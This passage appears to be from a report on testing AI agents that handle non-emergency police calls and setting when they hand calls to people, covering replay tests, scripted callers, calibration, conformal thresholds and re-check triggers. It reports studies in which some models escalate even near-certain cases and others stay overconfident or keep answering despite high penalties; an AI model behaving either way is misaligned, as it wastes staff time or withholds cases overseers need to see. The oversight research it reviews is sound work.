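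Other announcements also focus on call volume and staff time. CBS News reported how many calls Lake County's agent had handled. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) presents Boulder's new agent as a way to give dispatchers more time for urgent calls, and *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls* (Baldock, 2026) describes the British 101 system similarly. None gives a miss rate, and there appears to be no published miss rate for any AI agent on a police telephone line.

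A supplier may have no better evidence to offer a deployer privately. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a visit to an American 911 centre that uses automatic translation for text messages. The staff in charge of the tool had received no evaluation data from the software provider, and nobody was checking the translations afterwards. A deployer in that position has to run its own test.

### Replaying recorded calls

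The police service can start by playing old recordings to the agent and comparing its decisions with what happened later. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues did this in Bergen, Norway, in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (2026), with a model that combined the words of a call with the patient's medical history. Of the 2,980 calls they used, 684 were from patients who had had a stroke. The model recognised 81% of the strokes and correctly ruled out stroke in 79.6% of the other calls.

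Strokes made up 23% of these calls, a far higher share than a dispatch centre normally receives. The test needs serious cases added in this way because a random sample contains too few. If 2% of noise complaints are serious, as in the working estimate of 200 in 10,000, then 1,000 random recordings include only about 20 serious ones. An agent that caught all 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as about 15%. If it caught all of 300 serious calls, that limit would fall to about 1%. The police service would need about a year and a half of recordings to find 300 serious calls, even if it could identify every one.

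The extra serious cases distort any figure that depends on how common such cases are, so the deployer has to recalculate that figure for its normal mix of calls. More than half of the calls that the Bergen model flagged were strokes. If only 1% of calls were strokes, the same model would flag about 2,100 of every 10,000 calls, and only 81 of those would be strokes. It would still miss 19% of strokes.

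The source of the extra calls also matters, because the serious calls that are easiest to find are those staff recognised at the time, and these are probably the easiest for an agent too. Iversen and colleagues therefore looked separately at 14 strokes that call-takers had failed to recognise. The model caught nine of them, or 64%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from 35% to 87%. A police service can look for similar calls by starting with assault reports and ambulance visits, then searching for earlier noise complaints about the same address.

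The deployer needs a reference standard for these calls that does not depend on the call-taker's decision, since human call-takers in some services miss about half of the urgent cases. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, an English study of telephone triage by people, uses two: whether an emergency department judged that the caller needed immediate or very urgent care, and whether a hospital admitted the caller within 24 hours. By the second standard, under-triage was more likely between midnight and 6 a.m. and in calls of under five minutes. The deployer should therefore include plenty of short calls and night calls in its sample.

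The deployer should also record what the sample leaves out. The Bergen researchers had to exclude calls about children, pregnancy and psychiatric problems on the advice of an ethics committee, and the centre had already deleted its recordings from 2018. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* uses real conversations from an emergency department but excludes the most critically ill patients. Good results on the remaining calls don't show how the agent would perform on the excluded groups, so the deployer should not let it handle such calls on the basis of that test.

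A recording cannot show whether the agent would have asked the right questions. The agent hears the answer to "What are they shouting?" without having had to think of the question, and if nobody asked it, the agent cannot find out. The tester can pause the recording before each of the call-taker's questions and note what the agent would have asked, but the recording contains answers only to the questions the call-taker asked.

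### Scripted callers and hidden danger

To test the agent's questions, the deployer needs callers who can answer them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting a model ask questions and giving it replies written in advance. For the police line, an actor could complain about banging furniture and work from a sheet of further facts to reveal only when asked. If the agent asks what he can hear, he mentions a woman yelling. If it asks only for the address and whether the noise is continuing, he doesn't mention the yelling, and the tester records a miss if the agent closes the call.

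Testers can also use scripts to change one detail at a time. In the ChatGPT Health study, Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3% to 13%, and slightly more than half of all changes were towards less urgent care. A police service could run the same call with and without the remark "They're always like this" to check whether the remark makes the agent more likely to close the case.

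Some scripts should turn serious late in the call. One caller might describe a party for two minutes and then, after the agent has recorded a noise complaint, say that someone has started screaming. Another caller might mention the screaming just as the agent is reading out the telephone number. These calls show whether the agent changes its decision when it hears something new. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test this, because each chatbot received only one message.

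Some recordings of serious cases will contain no sign of danger that even a better agent could have detected, often because the violence began after the call. The tester should keep these calls in the sample but count them separately, because they show how much risk will remain however well the agent performs at intake. Two reviewers should identify them without knowing what the agent decided, because knowing which cases it missed makes it tempting to call them all undetectable.

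The tests need separate scripts for callers who cannot speak freely. Experienced call-takers and people who work with victims of domestic violence could help write them. One caller might pretend to order a pizza, another might give only one-word answers, and a third might say nothing and press a key. The tester should mix these calls with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a wrong number for a pizza restaurant or a tired man who answers in single words. Otherwise an agent could pass by transferring every odd call, and the deployer would not learn how many ordinary callers it would send to staff.

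These scripts can show that the key press works and that the agent does not ask a frightened caller to explain aloud, but not how often real victims would use the key or what they would say instead. An actor also knows that nothing will happen if the agent fails. Results from scripted calls should therefore stay separate from the miss rate on real recordings.

### Accents and languages

An agent may recognise danger in one caller's words and miss it in another's. The Daily Chronicle reported in 2026 (*Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*) that a city technology officer had warned the fire department years earlier that experimenting with AI on 911 medical calls posed equity risks. An average miss rate can hide differences between groups of callers, especially if most test calls come from one group.

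The paired design that Guey and colleagues used is a good way to look for them. Speakers with different accents can read the same script over an ordinary phone line, with the same background noise. If the agent passes on a call from one speaker and closes the identical call from another, the difference in speech is the likely cause. The tester should repeat each call several times, because an agent can also give different answers to the same recording.

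A deployer that tests with translated scripts needs separate results for each language. In Guey and colleagues' study, the average effect of describing a person as a woman instead of a man was about twice as large in Chinese as in English, while the effect of describing a suspect as Black was about twice as large in English as in Chinese. The overall averages for the two languages were nearly the same, so a deployer that looked only at those would have missed both differences.

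Guey and colleagues gave the models written transcripts, so their test did not cover speech recognition. At the 911 centre described in *LLMs in the Real World*, the researchers supplied phrases with dialect, idioms, typing errors and a mixture of languages. A police service should use spoken equivalents of such phrases and save the agent's transcript of each call. The transcripts show whether the agent misheard "He's hitting her" or heard it correctly and still closed the case. The supplier would have to fix these two errors in different ways.

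Pairs of calls can reveal a difference between the groups tested, but detecting a small difference takes many pairs. They also provide little evidence about accents that weren't included. If the agent does much worse in one language, the police service can send calls in that language straight to a person until the supplier has fixed the problem.

### Running the agent silently beside staff

In a silent run, the agent listens to live calls and records what it would do, while human call-takers handle them as usual. This tests the agent on the current mix of calls, with real telephone faults and background noise. It also shows how many calls the agent would pass to staff, which a test with added serious cases cannot show directly.

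The call-takers must not see the agent's decision, because it could influence them, just as call-takers' rankings influenced officers in Gillooly's study. If seeing the decision led them to agree with it, the agent would look more accurate than it was.

Comparing the agent with the staff finds only the calls on which they disagree. Suppose a three-month run includes 2,500 noise complaints, 50 of them serious, and that the staff recognise 30 of the 50 while the agent recognises 35, including 25 of the same calls. The comparison would reveal the 15 serious calls that only one of them recognised, but not the 10 that both treated as minor. To find those 10, the police service has to search for later assault reports and ambulance visits, as it would when checking closed cases after launch.

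The silent agent also depends on the call-takers' questions, and callers who know they are talking to a machine may hang up, give shorter answers or demand a person at once. The police service can find out how callers react only by letting the agent speak to a small number of real callers while a call-taker listens to every call, ready to take over.

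## Setting the point at which the agent must hand over

Some noise complaints pass all five conditions of the admission rule but still leave a little doubt, for instance because the caller hesitates before saying he has heard nobody shouting. The agent can never be certain that such a call is harmless, so the police service has to decide how much doubt should lead to a handoff. The answer depends on the drawbacks of a handoff and how bad it would be to miss a serious case.

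### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that a call is serious, *h* the cost of handing it to a person, and *m* the cost of missing it if it is serious. If the agent keeps the call, the expected cost is *pm*. If the agent hands it over, the cost is *h*, whether the call is serious or not. A handoff is therefore the cheaper choice when *pm* is greater than *h*:

Hand over when *p* > *h* ÷ *m*

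If missing a serious call is as bad as making 500 handoffs, the agent should hand over any call with more than a 1 in 500 (0.2%) chance of being serious. That includes a call that is 99.7% likely to be harmless.

This version assumes that a handoff always prevents the harm. But a dispatcher can misread the call too, and a patrol car can arrive too late. If a handoff prevents the harm only with probability *q*, it costs *h* plus *p*(1 − *q*)*m*, the expected harm that happens anyway. Comparing this with *pm* gives:

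Hand over when *p* > *h* ÷ (*qm*)

If handoffs prevent the harm half the time, the threshold in the example doubles to 0.4%. A slow or careless response makes handoffs less worthwhile, but the police service would usually do better to improve the response than to raise the threshold.

The working estimate is that 2% of noise complaints are serious, ten times the 0.2% threshold. An agent that knows only that a call is about noise should hand it over. It can keep the call only if the answers to its questions bring the estimated chance that the complaint is serious below 0.2%.

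### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule goes back to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, the machine should decline when the probability of the first class is between *c* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.2, it would label a call "serious" if the probability that it is serious is above 80%, label it "minor" if that probability is below 20%, and decline in between. A police agent needs only the lower limit, because it hands over serious calls as well as doubtful ones.

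Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in practice they usually are not. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), warns against using the rule with confidence scores that a system has only estimated from data. All of an AI agent's scores are estimated this way, so the police service can use the formula to decide what to aim for, but not to find which score on the agent's own scale achieves it.

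The reject option also assigns a fixed penalty to handing over, however well the person who takes over does. In learning to defer, the system takes the human expert's performance into account when it learns which cases to answer and which to pass on. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, trace this work to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with the fact that an expert's performance can vary. On the police line, *q* may be lower at the end of a night shift than at the start.

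The right formula also depends on what the person taking over can get wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a small model that can pass a task to a stronger one, which succeeds with probability *q*. The small model should pass on the task when its own chance of success is below *q* − *h*/*m*. If *q* is 90% and *h*/*m* is 0.2%, the threshold is a 10.2% risk of error, whereas *h*/(*qm*) gives a threshold of 0.22%. The results differ so much because Shaikh's stronger model fails at 10% of all tasks, including ones that the small model would have got right. On the police line, a dispatcher who takes over a minor call, such as one about a loud party, does not make it serious, so *h*/(*qm*) is more suitable there.

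Shaikh's model also includes the option of waiting for more evidence. On a phone call, the agent can do this by asking another question, which may settle the doubt in ten seconds and avoid the handoff.

### An example with 100,000 calls

Suppose an agent receives 100,000 calls, of which 1,000 are serious, and the police service can choose between two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Difference |
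|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 95% | 99% | |
| **Specificity** | 90% | 70% | |
| **Serious calls missed** | 50 | 10 | 40 fewer |
| **Serious calls handed over** | 950 | 990 | 40 more |
| **Minor calls handed over** | 9,900 | 29,700 | 19,800 more |
| **All handoffs** | 10,850 | 30,690 | 19,840 more |

The stricter setting catches 40 more serious calls but makes 19,840 more handoffs, or 496 for each extra serious call caught. It is worth choosing only if missing a serious call is worse than making 496 handoffs. If handoffs prevent the harm in only 80% of serious calls, that number rises to 620.

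An average would hide this, because 950 of the 990 calls handed over under the stricter setting would have reached a person under the looser setting anyway. Including them brings the average to only 31 handoffs for each serious call found. The comparison agrees with the formula, since 40 serious calls among 19,840 is a probability of 1 in 496.

A setting between these two may be better than either. If the more suspicious half of the 19,840 calls contained 30 of the 40 serious ones, catching those 30 would take 331 handoffs per serious call, and catching the other ten would take 992. A police service that considered a miss as bad as 600 handoffs should then have the agent hand over only the more suspicious half, even though the stricter setting is better than the looser one. The service should therefore test more than two settings.

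The cost of a handoff is fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies human reviewers' time by their hourly pay. If a dispatcher earning $40 an hour spends four minutes on each call, a handoff costs about $2.67, and 496 handoffs take about 33 hours and cost about $1,320.

The cost of a miss is much harder to estimate. If *m* is set to the $800,000 award in the New York 911 case, the threshold is 1 in 300,000. The police service would need about 900,000 calls with no serious ones among them to show that a group of calls was that safe. Most missed calls do not end in a death, so a realistic average cost would be lower. Some police services may refuse to put a price on an assault, but if they choose the looser setting over the stricter one, they are still treating a miss as no worse than 496 handoffs.

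### When the model's confidence is wrong

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 2% of the calls it rates at 2% turn out to be serious. Small errors matter a lot when the threshold is low. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that a constant bias in a model's estimates shifts its effective threshold by the same amount. If an agent rates every call one percentage point too low, a threshold of 0.2% works like a threshold of 1.2%.

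Some recent models are about as well calibrated as a person, and others are much worse. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who guesses among four options and gives each guess a 25% chance of being right scores 0.1875.

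Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, and the one human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so it does not measure calibration alone. The questions covered topics such as mental arithmetic and the exact wording of novels, which are very different from triage.

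DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models hand over at sensible points. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then chose whether to act on each one or escalate. The researchers told each model how accurate predictions of that kind were and estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. That threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which tended to escalate even when a prediction was almost certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

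Without that information about accuracy, the models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. An average can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's apparent confidence averaged 80% and its accuracy averaged 78%, but its confidence was up to 38 percentage points too low in some situations and up to 27 points too high in others.

Some models decide better when the instructions say how bad a wrong action is compared with an escalation. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, its share of correct decisions barely changed, from 62% to 64%. The share rose to 79% when the model also reasoned at length before deciding. Further training raised it to almost 100%, but mainly by teaching the model to calculate with a supplied accuracy figure. Without that figure, the share fell to about 84%. On a police line, nobody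 can tell the agent how likely it is to be right about a particular caller.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap between estimates and decisions. The researchers told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0 to 100, and let them decline to answer. The models' confidence was often informative, but they kept answering when the penalty was high and lost heavily. It is therefore safer for the agent to supply the estimate as a score and for ordinary software to compare it with the threshold.

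A score can be useful even if its values are wrong, as long as serious calls tend to score higher than minor ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and estimate its chance for each. The estimates had some value as a ranking, since in pairs of one problem the model resolved and one it did not, the resolved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time.

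Even the ranking can fail. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), five out of six models stated confidence that was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong. That was one narrow task, but the chatbots in the psychiatric test were also highly confident whenever they missed an emergency. The police service should use its own recordings to check that the agent's score separates serious calls from minor ones, and to set the threshold.

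### Costs that differ between calls

The formula uses a single *m*, but missing a stabbing is worse than missing a shoving match. A threshold that is right on average will be too high for the most dangerous kinds of call. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies agents that pay invoices, sets separate error limits for different kinds of payment detail, because the average error over all the details can stay within its limit while errors in the payee's account exceed theirs. A police service could likewise set a lower threshold for calls that mention a child or an address with a history of violence.

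The service should set these thresholds itself, because models differ in how much they respond to the stakes. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in which an agent could act or ask the user first. Raising the stakes did not make one model less likely to act, but it reduced another's rate of acting by 65 percentage points. These figures are rough, because some pairs of scenarios differed in more than the stakes. Presenting the same question differently changed one model's rate of acting by up to 52.5 points.

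### Handoffs when staff are busy

A handoff also makes other callers wait. Saketos and colleagues model experts who take over cases from a language model and can handle only a limited number at a time. The best threshold accounts for the delay to later cases, so it changes with the length of the queue. In a simple version of the model, clearing a queue of 20 cases causes nearly four times as much waiting as clearing a queue of ten. In an experiment with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account was essential when new cases arrived before the experts had finished earlier ones, and made no difference otherwise.

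In the 100,000-call example, longer waits could cancel out the benefit of the stricter setting, which sends 990 serious callers to a person. If 5% of them gave up because of the longer queue, the police service would lose about 50 callers, more than the 40 extra that the setting caught.

The design that Saketos and colleagues propose would be risky on a police line. Their system keeps more of the doubtful cases as the queue grows, and every case when the queue is full. An agent that worked this way would close its most dangerous calls on the busiest nights instead of handing them over. The police service should instead find more staff for those hours or have its staff answer the most worrying calls first.

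Saketos and colleagues also describe how a system's mistakes can go uncorrected because experts check only the cases it hands over. If the system overestimates its accuracy on one kind of case, it stops handing those cases over and never gets the data that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest plausible accuracy until experts have checked enough cases. A police service that adjusted its threshold using only the calls that reached dispatchers would have the same problem, so it also needs to know how some of the closed calls turned out.

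### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold from test cases without assuming that the model's confidence is calibrated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it keeps the average error at or below a chosen limit. To limit the miss rate, the police service would collect *n* recordings of serious calls and have the agent score each one. It would then make the threshold stricter until:

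(missed calls + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ target miss rate

With 300 serious recordings, the agent may miss at most 14 if the target is 5% and at most two if the target is 1%. The added 1 stands for the next call, which the method treats as a possible miss. Because of it, a target of 1% requires at least 99 serious recordings even if the agent misses none, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples of recordings, so the threshold set from any one sample may do worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, they missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual results must have been above 10%.

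The proof requires the new calls to resemble the recorded ones closely enough that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. This condition fails if the supplier updates the model, the police service changes the agent's questions or callers begin to report different problems. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to adjust for a change of known size, but a police service will seldom know the size. The condition may not hold even on the first day, because the recorded callers were talking to a person.

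In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds for six open-weight models on one dataset and applied them to another on which the models made more errors than the target allowed. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusted the threshold along the way did no better after these abrupt changes between datasets, although adjusting the threshold did help when the change was gradual. A monitor given the outcome of every case correctly certified none of the 16 transfers, but a police service rarely learns the outcome of a call that the agent closed.

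Kotte also calculated the minimum share of cases a system must decline to meet an error target. If it would make errors in 24% of all cases and the target is 10% among the cases it keeps, it must decline at least 15.6% of them. This minimum is less informative when serious cases are rare. To reduce the share of serious calls from 1% to 0.05% among those it keeps, an agent would have to hand over at least 0.95% of calls, and that would be enough only if every call it handed over were serious. The looser setting in the 100,000-call example hands over nearly 11% to achieve about the same result.

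The method from 2022 can limit the miss rate but not the false omission rate. Its proof works only if a stricter threshold can never increase the error. A stricter threshold can't increase the number of misses, but it can raise the false omission rate by reducing the number of harmless calls the agent keeps.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to error rates of this kind. The extended guarantee is weaker if adding or removing one test case would move the threshold far, which may well happen when a sample contains few serious calls.

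### Delegation envelopes

An agent may take several actions during one call, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a "delegation envelope", a set of actions an organisation has approved in advance. In the simplest version, an action is inside the envelope if it matches what the user asked for, relies on acceptable evidence, follows the permitted procedure and is within the agent's authority. The agent may carry out actions inside the envelope, must ask about those at the boundary and must escalate or refuse the rest.

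In Armesto and Kolb's example, a company's agent rebooks a business trip. It may reserve a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200 and the airline data are less than 15 minutes old. It needs approval to buy the ticket. They also cover actions that are acceptable separately but not together. A company might let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not both for the same payment.

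In the second version, the agent is unsure of the answers, so to act it needs a minimum probability that all four are yes, and this minimum rises with the severity of the action. The requirement is hard to meet because four independent answers that are each 99% likely to be yes have only a 96% chance of all being yes.

The threshold formula produces the same pattern, because it requires the agent to be at least 1 − *h*/*m* certain that a call is minor. The table below uses invented values of *h* and *m* for a police agent.

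| Action | Harm if the call is serious, in handoffs | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask one more question before deciding** | 5 | 80% |
| **Record the complaint and leave it for a person to review** | 50 | 98% |
| **Close the complaint** | 500 | 99.8% |
| **Cancel a patrol car that is on its way** | 5,000 | 99.98% |

Setting the handover point by how hard an action is to undo is useful when a case may be more serious than it looks. A police service can tell that closing a complaint is harder to put right than leaving it for review, even when it doesn't know how dangerous the call is. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly recommends stricter standards for irreversible actions than for handling information. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that thorough monitoring can make an agent more expensive than a person for tasks with serious consequences.

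However, the four questions are about permission, and a permitted action can still be a mistake. An agent may be sure that it has the authority to close a noise complaint when the noise is coming from an assault. A police service that adopted the envelope would have to add a test for whether the call is serious. Armesto and Kolb, executives at Taller Technologies, present the idea as a research agenda and have no data on whether it prevents harm.

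### Thresholds and fixed rules

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires the agent to escalate. The admission rule contains several, such as the caller having heard screaming. A trigger applies however small the agent thinks the danger is, but whether a threshold is reached depends on the agent's estimate.

Danger often shows in a combination of weak signs, which a threshold can take into account. A pause, a lowered voice and a second call that week might each be too common to justify a trigger, but together they could raise the probability that a call is serious well above 0.2%. A threshold also makes the police service state how many handoffs it will accept to catch one more serious call. Triggers involve the same trade-off, but it is easier to overlook. A trigger that sends 5,000 calls a year to dispatchers and catches two serious ones requires 2,500 handoffs for each,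 five times as many as the stricter setting in the example.

A badly chosen trigger can also look better in a test than it is. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words, and it agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important respect. Similarly, a police agent that listened only for the word "screaming" would miss a caller who said "she's yelling for help".

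One argument for triggers is that very small probabilities are hard to check. To confirm that a group of calls is below the 0.2% threshold, the police service would need about 1,500 calls from it, none of them serious, and would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed. A trigger doesn't require this estimate. Dispatchers can predict when it will make the agent hand over, and a reviewer can tell from a recording whether the agent followed it.

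Models also follow explicit rules more reliably than they judge when to ask. When Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled whether to act or ask, the models decided correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without such policies, all ten models asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when carrying out the task. However, the models in the policy tests received the relevant facts in writing, whereas an agent on the telephone must recognise that a caller has described screaming before it can apply a rule about it.

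The police service can use both triggers and a threshold, provided that the score can only add handoffs. The agent first hands over any call that meets a trigger, then applies the threshold to the rest. If a caller says that the people upstairs are screaming along to a song, the agent hands the call over even if it rates the danger at 0.05%. If another call meets every condition for staying with the agent, but the caller whispers and keeps breaking off and the agent rates the danger at 3%, the agent hands that call over too.

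With this trigger, the agent will hand over some calls about harmless singing to dispatchers. If dispatchers find that none of several hundred such calls was serious, the police service can rewrite the trigger, but the agent should not be able to make an exception during a call.

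## Re-checking the stakes while a case is open

Even if the agent assesses a noise complaint correctly at intake, violence can start twenty minutes later. The agent should therefore keep the complaint open for a set time, such as two hours, instead of closing it when the caller hangs up.

Ambulance services have the same problem whenever a patient has to wait. In England in July 2026, ambulances took an average of 1 hour 51 minutes to reach patients in the third of the four main priority categories and 2 hours 25 minutes to reach those in the fourth, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026). About one in ten patients in the fourth category waited more than five and a half hours. Call-takers had ranked these patients after a short telephone call, and a patient can deteriorate long before the ambulance arrives.

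### Triggers during a case

One AI call-taker on sale to American emergency centres already has several triggers of this kind. According to Motorola Solutions' fact sheet *Non-Emergency Call Agent* (2026), the agent checks everything the caller says for signs of an emergency and transfers the call to a person as soon as it detects one. Repeat calls, a long silence and an overlong call also set off its safeguards, and callers can ask for a person at any time. The fact sheet does not give the length of silence or the number of repeat calls required. A deployer should ask, because a five-second limit on silence would produce far more transfers than a sixty-second one.

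Checking every remark helps because callers may mention danger unprompted, sometimes after the agent has finished its safety questions.

Silence is harder to interpret. A caller who stops talking may be looking for a pen, or someone may have walked into the room. In Wales in September 2021, a man who had cut himself on broken glass rang 999, and the line went dead while the call-taker was telling him how to stop the bleeding. Healthcare Management's *Man dies waiting nine-and-a-half hours for ambulance* reports that the call-taker tried five times to reconnect and that the man died before help came. When a bleeding man stops answering, his case becomes more worrying, even though nobody has learned anything new about the wound.

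Under NHS England's current rules (*Ambulance Quality Indicators*, 2026), a clinician may decide that a patient with a minor problem can safely wait overnight for another service. If the patient doesn't answer a follow-up call in the morning, the ambulance service should raise the case's priority and send someone. Police in Greensboro instead closed unanswered cases as "unfounded". On a noise line, the right response depends on who doesn't answer. A neighbour who doesn't answer at midnight is probably asleep, but if someone who may be the victim doesn't answer, the agent should pass the case to a person.

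A second call about the same problem is a stronger sign, but it helps only if someone has time to act on it. *Charles Devos* (Davies, 2024), a coroner's report, describes a man in Cornwall whose family rang 999 at 10:55 pm because he had severe abdominal pain. They rang again at 11:47 pm, and the call-taker could hear him screaming. The call-taker consulted a clinician, who had no time to assess him and put him back in the queue. A clinician rang at 3:15 am. The man died later that day of a treatable bowel condition. Davies blamed extreme pressure on the service, not the staff who took the calls.

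Repeat calls are uncommon enough for a deployer to send them all to a person. In *Nationwide study of emergency care quality for patients with substance use disorders*, 4% of the comparison group called again within 24 hours of receiving only telephone advice, compared with 15% of patients with both a mental illness and a substance use disorder. An agent that learned to take frequent callers less seriously would therefore do so with many of these patients.

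The admission rule for noise complaints already sends any second complaint about the same address to a person. The police service should also reopen the first complaint, and match calls by the address complained about as well as the caller's telephone number, since the second caller may live in another flat.

Elapsed time is the simplest trigger for a re-check, and it would have exposed the delay in Milwaukee however the case was labeled. In England, some patients in the second-highest category may get a further telephone assessment before the service sends an ambulance. The service can hold back the ambulance for up to 5 minutes while a clinician decides whether the case is suitable, and for up to another 10 while it waits for the assessment. If the time runs out, the case automatically returns to its original place in the ambulance queue. A police service could copy this design and send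 a complaint to a dispatcher, rather than let it close automatically, if nobody has re-checked it on time. The English protection is weaker when the service is under extreme pressure, because the limits can then rise to 10 and 30 minutes.

Official response times can leave out part of a patient's wait. NHS England restarts the clock when a clinician reassesses a patient and moves them to a higher category. If a patient waits three hours before being moved up and the ambulance arrives ten minutes later, the official response time is ten minutes. A deployer should record the time since first contact as well as the time since the upgrade.

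New facts can also come from other systems. Twenty minutes after the complaint, someone in the same flat might ask for an ambulance, or an officer might record an arrest there. Ordinary software can compare each new record with every pending complaint, even if the caller doesn't get in touch again. In a block of flats, the software should match the flat number where it has one. Otherwise an ambulance call from one flat would reopen every noise complaint in the building.

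The last kind of trigger concerns steps that are each minor. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may take many actions that each have low stakes but together have severe consequences. They argue that reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may come too late. They propose that people set the conditions for escalation in advance. Their paper is philosophical and does not test the proposal.

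Suppose the agent accepts a complaint from the woman who cannot hear voices over the music, and marks it for a second look. It postpones the follow-up call because other callers are waiting, later sends her a text message instead, and closes the case when she doesn't reply. Each step is defensible, but the second look never happens. A rule that sends a case to a person once the agent has postponed or weakened a check twice in that case would prevent this.

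### How dispatch centres check on people who are waiting

For *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Swedish ambulance dispatchers, who described reassessing and reordering the queue of patients below the top priority while keeping some ambulances free for emergencies. Hill and colleagues recommend that employers support reassessment during long waits, but interviews can't show how often reassessment finds a patient who has become worse.

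The Scottish Ambulance Service's *Timed Admissions (Protocol 46) Welfare Call Back Process* sets out how call-takers check on patients waiting to go to hospital within an agreed time. A call-taker rings during the last 30 minutes of that time, and then about once an hour until the ambulance arrives, to ask whether the patient's condition has worsened. If it has, or if there is any doubt, the call-taker opens a new emergency call and asks all the questions again. No information carries over from the old record, so an earlier mistake cannot pass into the new one unnoticed. A clinical adviser must be involved by the third callback.

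If nobody answers, staff look for another number, search live calls for the same name or address, and ask the hospital whether the patient has arrived. A supervisor also listens to the original call again. An AI agent could do the searches in seconds.

A welfare call can fail because it reaches the wrong person. In July 2021, a neighbour rang the West Midlands Ambulance Service about a man who couldn't walk. About two hours later, a paramedic with no training in welfare calls rang the neighbour back, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report Shaun Mansell* (2021). Nobody spoke to the man himself for more than eight hours, and he was dead when the ambulance arrived. The medical evidence could not establish whether the delay contributed to his death. The Scottish procedure guards against this by having the person on the telephone check on the patient while the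 call-taker stays on the line. A police service can't ask that of the man in the block of flats, because he would have to go to a violent neighbour's door.

Relying on the caller to report a change is also risky. In Wales, a script for ambulance calls told callers to ring back during the wait only if the patient got worse. In *Brian James*, the coroner (Morgan, 2024) warned that callers might not recognise deterioration or might feel unable to ring again. The case concerned a 91-year-old man who had hit his head in a fall and was talking normally when police and firefighters helped him. The ambulance took about nine hours, and the crew found him deeply unconscious. The noise agent's advice to call 911 if the screaming starts has the same weakness.

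Staff who decide which cases to re-check may overlook those that looked minor. *Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* covers 493,211 episodes in Spain and found that re-evaluation was more common at the high-urgency levels. This makes sense for patients known to be ill, but it does little for serious cases labeled as minor. Re-checking all cases on a fixed schedule covers both groups.

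### How often a second assessment raises the priority

*Changes of triage by GPs during the course of prehospital emergency situations* covers 240 emergency patients in a rural Norwegian community. General practitioners gave each patient a priority when first notified and reassessed it when they saw the patient. They raised the priority of 26 (11%) and lowered that of 101 (42%). *Utilisation of a GP-staffed emergency response unit*, a larger Norwegian study, covers visits by a nurse and doctor. Among patients the dispatch centre had ranked as urgent, one level below acute, the nurse on site put 3.5% at the highest level and 15.1% at the second highest.

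Like the escalation rates from Melbourne and Eugene, these figures combine early mistakes in assessment with real changes in the cases. The rural study classifies all 26 of its upgrades as initial under-triage.

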